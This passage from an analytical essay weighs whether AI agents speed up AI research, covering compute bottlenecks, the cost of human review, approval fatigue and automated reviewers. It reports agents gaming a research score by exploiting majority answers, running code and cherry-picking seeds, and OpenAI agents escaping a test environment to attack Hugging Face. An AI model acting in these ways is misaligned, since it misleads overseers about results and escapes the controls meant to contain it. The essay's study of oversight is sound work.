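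The disagreement is partly about rounding. An estimate of 1.97 with wide error bars is no better evidence for "below 2" than for "above 2", so Anthropic's public wording was falsely reassuring. But Anthropic may also have been answering a narrower question. It said that research was not twice as fast as it would be without AI (the R&D speed-up), while METR compared the pace of model improvement with the past. As the table above shows, the pace can nearly double when the speed-up from AI is only about 1.6.

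The published estimates have not risen steadily:

| When (2026) | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| April | 1.86 or 4.28 times the old pace, depending on the break point |
| August | Research faster because of AI, by less than 2 times |
| September | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | The threshold "may imminently" be met |
| 10 November | The threshold is met, on expected progress |

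The September figure comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate of about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model. That estimate rose to METR's 1.9 once the analysis included more unreleased models. Anthropic's measurements have therefore changed less than its position since the spring, mostly staying between 1.5 and 2.

The two November statements appeared in the S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Cotra, writing between the two, thought METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A reasonable objection is that the threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR's baseline may include a slow period. The threshold also refers to overall progress, whereas AECI covers well-specified tasks. But the policy requires only that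 AI is a plausible cause, and METR's 80% easily meets that standard.

In the amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not concede that its current models had doubled its pace. The policy allows this, which is sensible for an early warning because proof of a doubling can come only after it has happened. But outsiders can't check the expectation. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

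## Does scarce computing power limit the gain?

Researchers can't know whether an idea improves a model until they train a model with it and measure the result. With agents, a researcher might write the code for ten of these tests in the time one used to take. But each test needs chips for hours or weeks, and if the company's chips are already busy, most of the ten will have to wait. OpenAI says computing power is one of the limits on its research, and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

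Agents also use chips. According to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a family of models, the share of the company's research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI published neither the starting nor the final share, but agents must have started with 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. Customers compete for chips too, and OpenAI says demand for models is growing faster than capacity.

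*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the public evidence on how developers divide their research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments, meaning training that did not directly affect a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models are similar. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share that runs agents. If experiments use most of the chips, a company that wants to run many more agents will probably have to take chips from experiments.

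### One rule of thumb and a harsher version

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research includes a rule for how labour and compute combine:

R&D speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a company whose staff worked four times as fast, with four times the experiment compute, would do research four times as fast. The rule describes the speed of research at one moment and does not account for good ideas getting harder to find. Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

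Suppose agents make a developer's researchers 3.5 times as productive and its supply of chips stays the same. Its research then goes 3.5^0.55, or about 2.0, times as fast. A rival without agents could reach that speed only by adding chips, and would need 2^(1/0.45), or about 4.7, times as many.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of how much research slows when agents take chips from experiments. If the developer moved 30% of its experiment chips to agents, research would slow to 0.7^0.45, or about 85%, of its former speed. Raising productivity 1.34 times would make up for that, so the gain from agents that raise it 3.5 times would far outweigh the loss of chips.

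All this assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute to some degree. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. Suppose instead that labour and compute are hard to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights. The CES formula, which Kwa applied to code and other work, then becomes:

R&D speed-up = 1 / (0.55 / researcher uplift + 0.45 / compute growth)

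An uplift of 3.5 now makes research only about 1.65 times as fast. Even unlimited labour would make it at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast, because the 0.45 for compute remains however small the labour term becomes. The next table adds a middle case, an elasticity of 0.7, which economists have estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. All cases hold compute fixed.

| Elasticity | Uplift of 3.5 | Uplift of 10 | Unlimited labour |
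|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The debate over whether compute is a bottleneck is mostly about which row describes AI research. The rows give fairly similar results at an uplift of 3.5, so the answer matters less now than it will if agents make researchers ten or a hundred times as productive.

The weights are also uncertain. Greenblatt finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. At an elasticity of 1, an uplift of 3.5 would make research 2.4 times as fast with the first weights and 1.5 times as fast with the second. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would favour the lower figure.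 But that estimate dates from 2024 and covers the cost of particular models, so it may be a poor guide to a company's whole research budget.

### Estimates from company budgets

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly. They estimated staff numbers, pay, chip prices and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, that would suggest that one can replace the other.

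The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that labour and compute are easy to substitute. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments get more expensive as models grow, even while chips get cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

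Both estimates come from the same 27 data points, and neither is strong. Whitfill and Wu pieced together some of the pay data from job adverts and salary websites, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for that year implies it was nine times as large. A constant error in this ratio would not change the result, but a change in the ratio over time would. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio means the number of large experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

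The first estimate also changed, falling to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that progress in methods depends on experiment compute alone. In their model, agents that only saved researchers' time would not speed up progress. They chose this assumption because it was plausible and kept the mathematics simple, so it isn't evidence that labour doesn't matter.

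According to Chan and colleagues, Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate AI progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) quotes an Epoch AI post with a similar argument, that if labour and compute complement each other, a burst of progress from better software can last only until compute runs short. The post says nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can substitute for the other in AI research, and uses a figure of 0.7 from manufacturing as an example.

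The manufacturing figure is a weak analogy, since factory machines do a very different job from chips that test ideas. If it does apply, the maximum speed in the table is 6.4 times today's. That would rule out a runaway acceleration, but one developer could still double its pace.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that scarce compute need not prevent a large gain. They imagine a company with as much compute as today's developers but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a company with the same compute and many fast automated researchers to make far more.

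This doesn't quite follow. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company with a fiftieth of today's labour would do research about 28 times more slowly, while no amount of extra labour could make research much more than twice as fast as it is today. Both could be true if today's developers are near the point where extra labour stops helping much. That wouldn't be an odd coincidence, because companies hire people and buy chips according to how much each adds, which tends to keep the two in balance.

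An experiment would be more useful than any of these arguments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Smaller tests and better choices

Even if every idea needs testing, researchers can learn more from the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that a company can run many more experiments if small ones predict what will happen at full size. A company that can trust tests one thousandth the size of its best model can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size test. If agents learn to draw reliable conclusions from smaller tests than people can, the company could run more useful experiments without any new chips.

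Choosing experiments better would also save computing power. If only one idea in ten works, a researcher who can skip half of the bad ones needs a little over half as much computing power to find each good one. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Agents can also find bugs before a run starts. These gains all come from thinking harder about each experiment, which gets easier as agents improve.

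Efficiency gains help less than they seem to. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July, made several improvements on its own that got more output from the same hardware, which leaves more chips for experiments. But Whitfill and Wu note that better methods raise the effective compute of a company's experiments and of its final training runs by the same proportion. If the company uses the gain to train a stronger model, testing ideas at close to that model's level also takes more effective compute, so the company can run no more of these tests than before.

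Small tests may also miss some of the best ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others (2025), who found that pre-training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year when measured on small models but 2.5-fold on the largest. An improvement that matters mostly at large scale could look useless in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to train large models. If chips were scarce, they might look for different methods.

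Training runs have also been growing faster than the supply of chips. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures in the same paper, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's chips and its training runs grew at those rates, the number of full-sized tests it could run would fall by about a quarter every year. Companies will therefore rely more and more on small tests, whether or not agents get good at interpreting them.

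### Acceleration without new chips

Some researchers think AI progress could speed up greatly even if the number of chips stayed fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI does all of the research. They argue that better methods would then let the same chips do more AI research, which would find still better methods. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* restates the argument and adds that automation would speed up progress even if this feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

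Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If the number is more than one, each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs, so progress keeps accelerating. If it is less than one, progress slows down. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates this number for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and its ranges extend both above and below one.

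A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the loop in which AI improves AI. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, progress can run away only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off runaway progress, a possibility Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

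In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), agents have to become capable of more kinds of research task and also use less computing power per task. If they could do more kinds of task but used as much computing power on each, the company would have to spread the same chips over more work. If they used less computing power but could not do more kinds of task, the work that still needed people would limit progress.

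Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the biggest source of uncertainty was how fast AI gets cheaper to run. The simulations leave out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, so 49% is probably too high for a real company with a fixed number of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research output by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, the increase was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

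That conclusion depends on how fast methods were already improving. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026), which they also cite, estimates a fall to a tenth. With Ho's figure, the required increase drops from 15% to about 7% a point, so the 9% implied by the reported fourfold gain would be enough. But that gain is very likely too high. A 2.5-fold gain would imply about 6% a point, which is too little under either assumption.

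### Working backwards from a doubling

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before offers another way to test the formulas. Cotra worked back from it to the researcher uplift it would require:

1. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. Anthropic's training compute was growing at its usual rate, so better methods must account for all of the acceleration. Methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty.
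2. Better methods require labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute is on trend, the labour has to rise by the square of that number, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human staff grows at about its old rate. The uplift from AI must therefore keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that it needs to be around 10.

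The first step fits Greenblatt's guess that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from bigger training runs. On that split, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, that requires an uplift of 5.3.

The second step depends heavily on the weights. An uplift of 3.7 is enough if labour's exponent is 0.7, but an exponent of 0.3 requires an uplift of 21. The result also depends on whether experiment compute stayed on trend. METR was confident about training compute, but it never finished checking how Anthropic divided its chips. If Anthropic had given its capabilities researchers 50% more experiment compute than usual, the 5.3 would fall to 3.8.

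The starting point may also be too high, since METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The table uses Greenblatt's weights to show what different contributions from AI would require. The 1.6 and 1.3 are Anthropic's new pace, 1.9 times the old one, divided by the pace it would have had without AI. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18 times the old one if AI caused 80% of the rise (1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6), and 1.45 times if AI caused half (1.9 / 1.45 = 1.3).

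| Pace of model improvement compared with the pace without AI | Speed-up in methods needed | Uplift needed, elasticity 1 | Uplift needed, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 5.3 | Impossible |

An uplift of 2 to 3, the likely range for mid-2026, is easily enough to produce a contribution of 1.3. It is nearly enough to produce 1.6 if the elasticity is 1, and better models had probably raised the uplift by October. If AI alone doubled Anthropic's pace, the elasticity must be above 0.5, at least with these weights. METR's result is therefore some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck, but that evidence is limited by the uncertainty in the estimate, which could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

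Anthropic seems to have expected scarce computing power to limit the gain severely. In April 2026 it estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than it was seeing. That would be around 40, if Anthropic meant the fourfold figure from its survey. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 40 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.55. Greenblatt thought 40 was far too high, and understood that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied about 8. Seven months later METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, while even the highest reports from Anthropic's staff put the uplift at only 12, so Greenblatt was probably right that 40 was far too high.

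### When a rival has more chips

All the leading developers are adding chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's later figure, from October, was that the computing power of the chips sold rose 2.5-fold a year. By Greenblatt's rule, if a developer's experiment compute grew at one of these rates, its research would go 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast after a year with no help from agents. To get the same speedup from labour alone, it would need an uplift of 2.1 to 2.7.

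Gains from compute and researcher uplift also multiply. Kwa calculated that if compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. Much of the gain would come from the chips. Models would improve less than five times as fast, because ideas get harder to find.

When comparing developers, only a difference in chips matters. Suppose a developer with few human gates gets an uplift of 3.5 and a more careful rival gets 2.5. With equal chips and an elasticity of 1, the first developer does research about 20% faster. The rival can close the gap with 50% more experiment compute, which is about four or five months of compute growth at recent rates. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first developer's advantage shrinks to about 10%, and the rival needs only 16% more experiment compute to close it.

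If the developer with light gating had half as many chips as its rival, its uplift would have to be about 1.8 times the rival's, or 4.4, for its research to keep up at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, it could never keep up, however productive its agents made its staff. Larger training runs, which Greenblatt thinks account for about a third of progress, also need chips, so the real disadvantage would be bigger.

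Light gating could therefore decide a race between developers with similar amounts of compute, but it would do little for one that is far behind on chips. Chan and colleagues note that many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024, so outsiders can't easily tell which situation applies.

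## How much speed does human review cost?

Light gating can raise a developer's researcher uplift above its rivals' only if human review takes up much of the time that agents have not already saved. No company publishes how many hours its researchers spend on review, so only a hypothetical example can give a rough idea of the effect.

Suppose one research cycle, from an idea to a result the team trusts, used to take 100 hours. Writing code, preparing data and analysing results took 60, experiments on the company's chips took 20, and human review of the plan, code and results took 20. Agents now do the 60 hours of work in 6, but the chips and the human reviewers are no faster than before. With full review, the cycle takes 6 + 20 + 20 = 46 hours. If the company cuts review to 5 hours, the cycle takes 31.

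Light gating is therefore about 1.5 times as fast as full review. Before agents, the same cut in review time would have shortened the cycle from 100 hours to 85, making it only 1.2 times as fast. Review now takes up a larger share of the cycle because agents sped up the other work. Better agents would raise the advantage of light gating only slightly. If they did their part instantly, the cycle would take 40 hours with full review and 25 with light gating, which is 1.6 times as fast. If experiments took 60 hours instead of 20, light gating would be only 1.2 times as fast.

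Review exists to catch mistakes, so some lightly reviewed cycles will fail where full review would have saved them. If a share p of them fail and the team has to start those again, a usable result takes 31 / (1 − p) hours on average:

| Share of lightly reviewed cycles that fail | Average hours per usable result | Speed compared with full review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 34 | 1.3 |
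| 20% | 39 | 1.2 |
| 33% | 46 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 62 | 0.7 |

The advantage disappears when about one cycle in three fails. This break-even failure rate falls to about one in five if the team notices each mistake only after another cycle has built on it, because each failure then wastes 62 hours instead of 31. It rises to nearly two in five if fully reviewed cycles also fail one time in ten. A mistake can also set a team back far more than a rerun would if it damages systems that other people are using.

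### One reviewer, many agents

The example follows a single cycle, but a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run several agents at once. While one agent waits for an experiment, the researcher can review another's work, so the human time each cycle takes matters more than the cycle's length. A researcher with 40 hours a week for review can complete two cycles at 20 hours each, or eight at 5 hours each. In this case, light gating gives four times the output, and three quarters of the lightly reviewed cycles would have to fail to erase the advantage.

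But eight cycles need four times as much experiment compute as two. If the company has enough chips for four cycles a week per researcher, light gating can at most double output, and that gain disappears if half the cycles fail. If two cycles a week already use all the chips, light gating adds nothing, and every failed cycle wastes scarce computing time. A developer with spare chips and overworked reviewers therefore has the most to gain from dropping gates, while one whose chips are already fully used would do better to check plans carefully before the experiments start.

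Reviewers' time seems to be getting scarcer. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that human code review had become a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, and that staff were producing far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Neither company says how long finished work waits for human review.

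Besides formal review, researchers also spend time stepping in while agents work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's data up to July involved at least one intervention. Some of those agents might have succeeded anyway, since people may interrupt to add a detail they forgot. But by October, agents working without help still finished only 35% of tasks of this length.

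A failure rate of 65% is about twice the one-in-three limit in the example, yet light gating can still save time on tasks this short. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person needs about 36 minutes for a six-hour task. At a 35% success rate, it would need about three attempts, or 1.7 hours, if each attempt had the same chance of working, which is still much faster than doing the task by hand. The failures matter little if a test program can pick out the successful attempt, but if a person has to inspect all three, the review time triples.

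Anthropic says that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended problems. Better agents are probably the main reason, but the rate would also fall if staff checked Claude's work less closely.

### Approvals that catch little

By default, Anthropic's coding agent used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

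Anthropic tested reviewers' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. They rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, which examines each action before the agent takes it, blocked 89% of the same commands.

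The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue. The automated check stayed equally reliable throughout. Adding human review to it would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the check missed. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6%.

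The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a researcher working on their own training run. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that more motivated reviewers would probably not have closed it.

People pay much more attention to some other requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan usually comes before the work starts and concerns something the user cares about, whereas permission requests can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day.

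In the invented example, the risk of cutting 15 hours of review therefore depends on which hours the company cuts. People catch very little when they approve single commands, and an automated check can replace that work. They probably catch a lot by reviewing plans. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who use the automated check ship about 25% more code changes, although teams that choose it may already have been more productive.

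Anthropic uses the automated check by default for its own work with Claude Code, so it has already removed many human approvals of individual commands. Customers can turn on the same check, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, so this lighter review is unlikely to give any one developer much of a lead.

### Passing the tests and passing review

A company could also use tests alone to decide whether finished code is good enough. METR (2026) measured how often human reviewers would disagree with the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent gets a real bug report from an open-source project and its fix is then tested. Four maintainers, who decide what code enters a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from three of these projects without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

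Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68% of those. Human review therefore blocks some good work as well as bad, which adds to the time lost to review.

Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and mistakes like these could ruin an experiment. Others were too long or ignored the project's style. Style matters much less in a script one researcher will use once than in software that many people maintain for years. The rejection rate for research code would probably be below one half for this reason alone.

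The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had one attempt, with no reviewer feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Many of Anthropic's staff believe Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026. The maintainers would probably object less often to code from current agents, though some of their complaints would remain.

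Between the tests and human review, a copy of Claude also checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website.

These bugs had all got past Anthropic's existing checks, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. But a company that wanted to replace its human reviewers would also need to know how often the AI reviewer would miss mistakes that people catch, and Anthropic has not published that. The sample also contains only bugs that caused visible trouble, and a bug that makes an experiment's result slightly wrong may never do so.

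If an AI reviewer caught a third of the mistakes in research too, it could make light gating noticeably faster. At a failure rate of 30%, the lightly gated team in the example is only 4% faster than the fully reviewed one. Catching a third of those failures before they waste any time would lower the rate to 20% and increase the team's lead to 19%.

### Nine agents and one open problem

Anthropic came closer to removing human gates altogether in an April 2026 experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 researched how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

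The problem suited agents because it had a numerical score:

score = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the best possible result is 80%, a score of 0.23 means the strong model gets 64.6% right, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

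Wen and colleagues used two small open models, so each training run took less than two hours. Each agent had its own workspace, which did not contain the correct answers, and could send its predictions to a server for scoring. The agents shared findings on a forum and stored code where the others could find it. People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents then chose their own ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next.

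The agents took five days to reach 0.97, working 800 hours in total at about $22 an hour. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They could start from the humans' versions of the earlier methods, and they had about seven times as many working hours if the two people worked eight-hour days. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the people were adapting known ones. But agents are cheap enough that a company can easily give them the extra hours, so the result is still impressive as a measure of what a company can get for its money.

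A little human direction, in the form of different starting points for the agents, helped a lot. Without it, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored below about 0.7, less than three times the human baseline. More detailed control made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of proposing ideas, planning and writing code, the agents rushed into full-scale tests. Left alone, they ran quick, small experiments first and moved to full-scale tests only when an idea looked promising.

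The finding about fixed steps comes from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale. A fixed workflow also differs from human review, since a good reviewer can let an agent change its plan. But the finding suggests that close control can make agents' work worse as well as slower.

### Gaming the score

The agents also tried to game the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives two examples. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak model. On a task of judging whether code worked, an agent simply ran the code. Some agents also trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best by chance.

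Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, and concluded that any use of automated researchers will require people to inspect both the results and the methods. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. About 5 hours of review, as in the invented example, may therefore be enough for a problem of this kind if the reviewers know what to look for.

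Anthropic then tested whether the methods, which the agents had developed on a dataset of chat preferences, also worked on mathematics and coding. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and even the coding score was twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding.

One of the agents' leading methods improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems. Anthropic tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so a better trial might have gone differently. Still, this kind of failure is expensive for a company with light human review, because the automated score was excellent and only an experiment on a much larger model showed that the method did not help there. A careful reviewer might have doubted that the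 method would transfer, but could hardly have been sure without the experiment.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in safety research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. If so, people will do more of their checking before a project starts, when they choose what to measure. That work takes skill and time, and a company that skimps on it may get agents that are very good at the wrong thing.

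### Research without a score

Much research has no score like this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

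Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for chips and full access to the web to write a paper good enough for the same conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on these questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

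Both papers were clear rejections, graded 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

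Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send their drafts to a second agent and to outside AI review tools, but this did not fix the work. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text and keeping the same approach. In this case the AI reviewers were good enough to find the problem, but the agents needed somebody to make them start again. A person who read those reviews on the second day could have done that in an hour or two, a small part of a six-day project.

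The study is small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers, including Kapoor, are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, though they recruited colleagues who disagreed with them. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model does not explain them. Both companies have since released more capable models, which may do better.

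AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the same group, argues that if problems like these last, even a hundredfold speed-up in the work that suits AI would lead to only a small gain overall, by Amdahl's law. In the invented example, that speed-up would cut the agents' work from 60 hours to 0.6 and the whole cycle to 40.6 hours, about 2.5 times as fast as before agents. The essay predicts quick gains on work that is easy to verify, such as making models more efficient, and leaves open whether developers need agents to do open-ended research in order to make rapid progress.

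Anthropic is more optimistic about what agents can do without research judgement. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude already does this well. It also suggests that models may acquire research judgement, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. Even if they don't, it says, people who spent nearly all their time setting directions could each steer far more work than they do now. Wen and colleagues add that better methods for supervising strong models with weak ones could help train agents to judge work that has no clear score.

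Automated reviewers have already proved better than people at checking single commands, and they will probably take over most of the checking of code and training runs. The evidence for letting them direct research is much weaker. In Anthropic's test, Claude's suggestions rarely beat researchers' good decisions, and Kirgis's agents could not act on good criticism.

Good automated reviewers would also reduce the advantage of light gating, because a careful rival could use them too. If these reviewers caught nearly everything that people catch, every developer could cut its 20 hours of review to 5 without much risk, and none would gain on the others. Light gating gives a developer an edge only if its rivals insist on human review that catches few mistakes, or if it accepts more mistakes than they do without serious consequences.

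### The oversight gap

A developer that requires little human review risks what Chan and colleagues call an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. A company's oversight capacity, which includes staff with the right expertise and their tools, limits how much oversight it can provide. But a company may leave that capacity unused, for example to save money or time.

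Agents can quickly widen the gap between the oversight their work needs and the oversight people can give it. If a researcher's agents complete four cycles a week and each needs 20 hours of review, the work needs 80 hours of oversight a week. A researcher who can give it 40 hours falls 40 hours short. Chan and colleagues add that agents may make more errors than people, or errors that are harder to notice, and that faster progress raises the stakes of each decision.

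Another worry is that researchers who no longer do the work themselves will lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The effects could take months to show up, so a developer that stops requiring human review might look faster at first, then slow down when it has to repair systems its staff no longer understand.

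But automation could also narrow the gap. If agents write the code, researchers have more time to check it. Agents also keep detailed records of what they did, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff would not accept. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects will be larger, and they propose that companies measure them.

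Three of the measures Chan and colleagues propose would help show how much light gating is worth. Companies could record how much time researchers spend on oversight, and list what agents may do with different levels of human approval. They could also track what share of agents' work turns out to have defects at each level of oversight. Whether light gating is worthwhile in the invented example depends on how that share compares between lightly reviewed and fully checked work. Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take the most effort to collect, because a company would have to label each piece of work with the review it received and then trace its defects back to it.

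## What have incidents and tighter controls done to the pace?

No company has published defect rates for lightly and heavily reviewed work, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened the rules for their agents at short notice. These restrictions are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on gating, although most of them limited what agents could reach, such as the internet or shared systems, and did not require a person to approve each step. Several also overlapped, and neither company has counted the improvements that reached a core training run before and after the restrictions.

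### OpenAI's stops, from July to October

According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then restricted its own research four times in less than three months:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
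| 20 July | Shut down the container service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions | Agents had compromised its research infrastructure |
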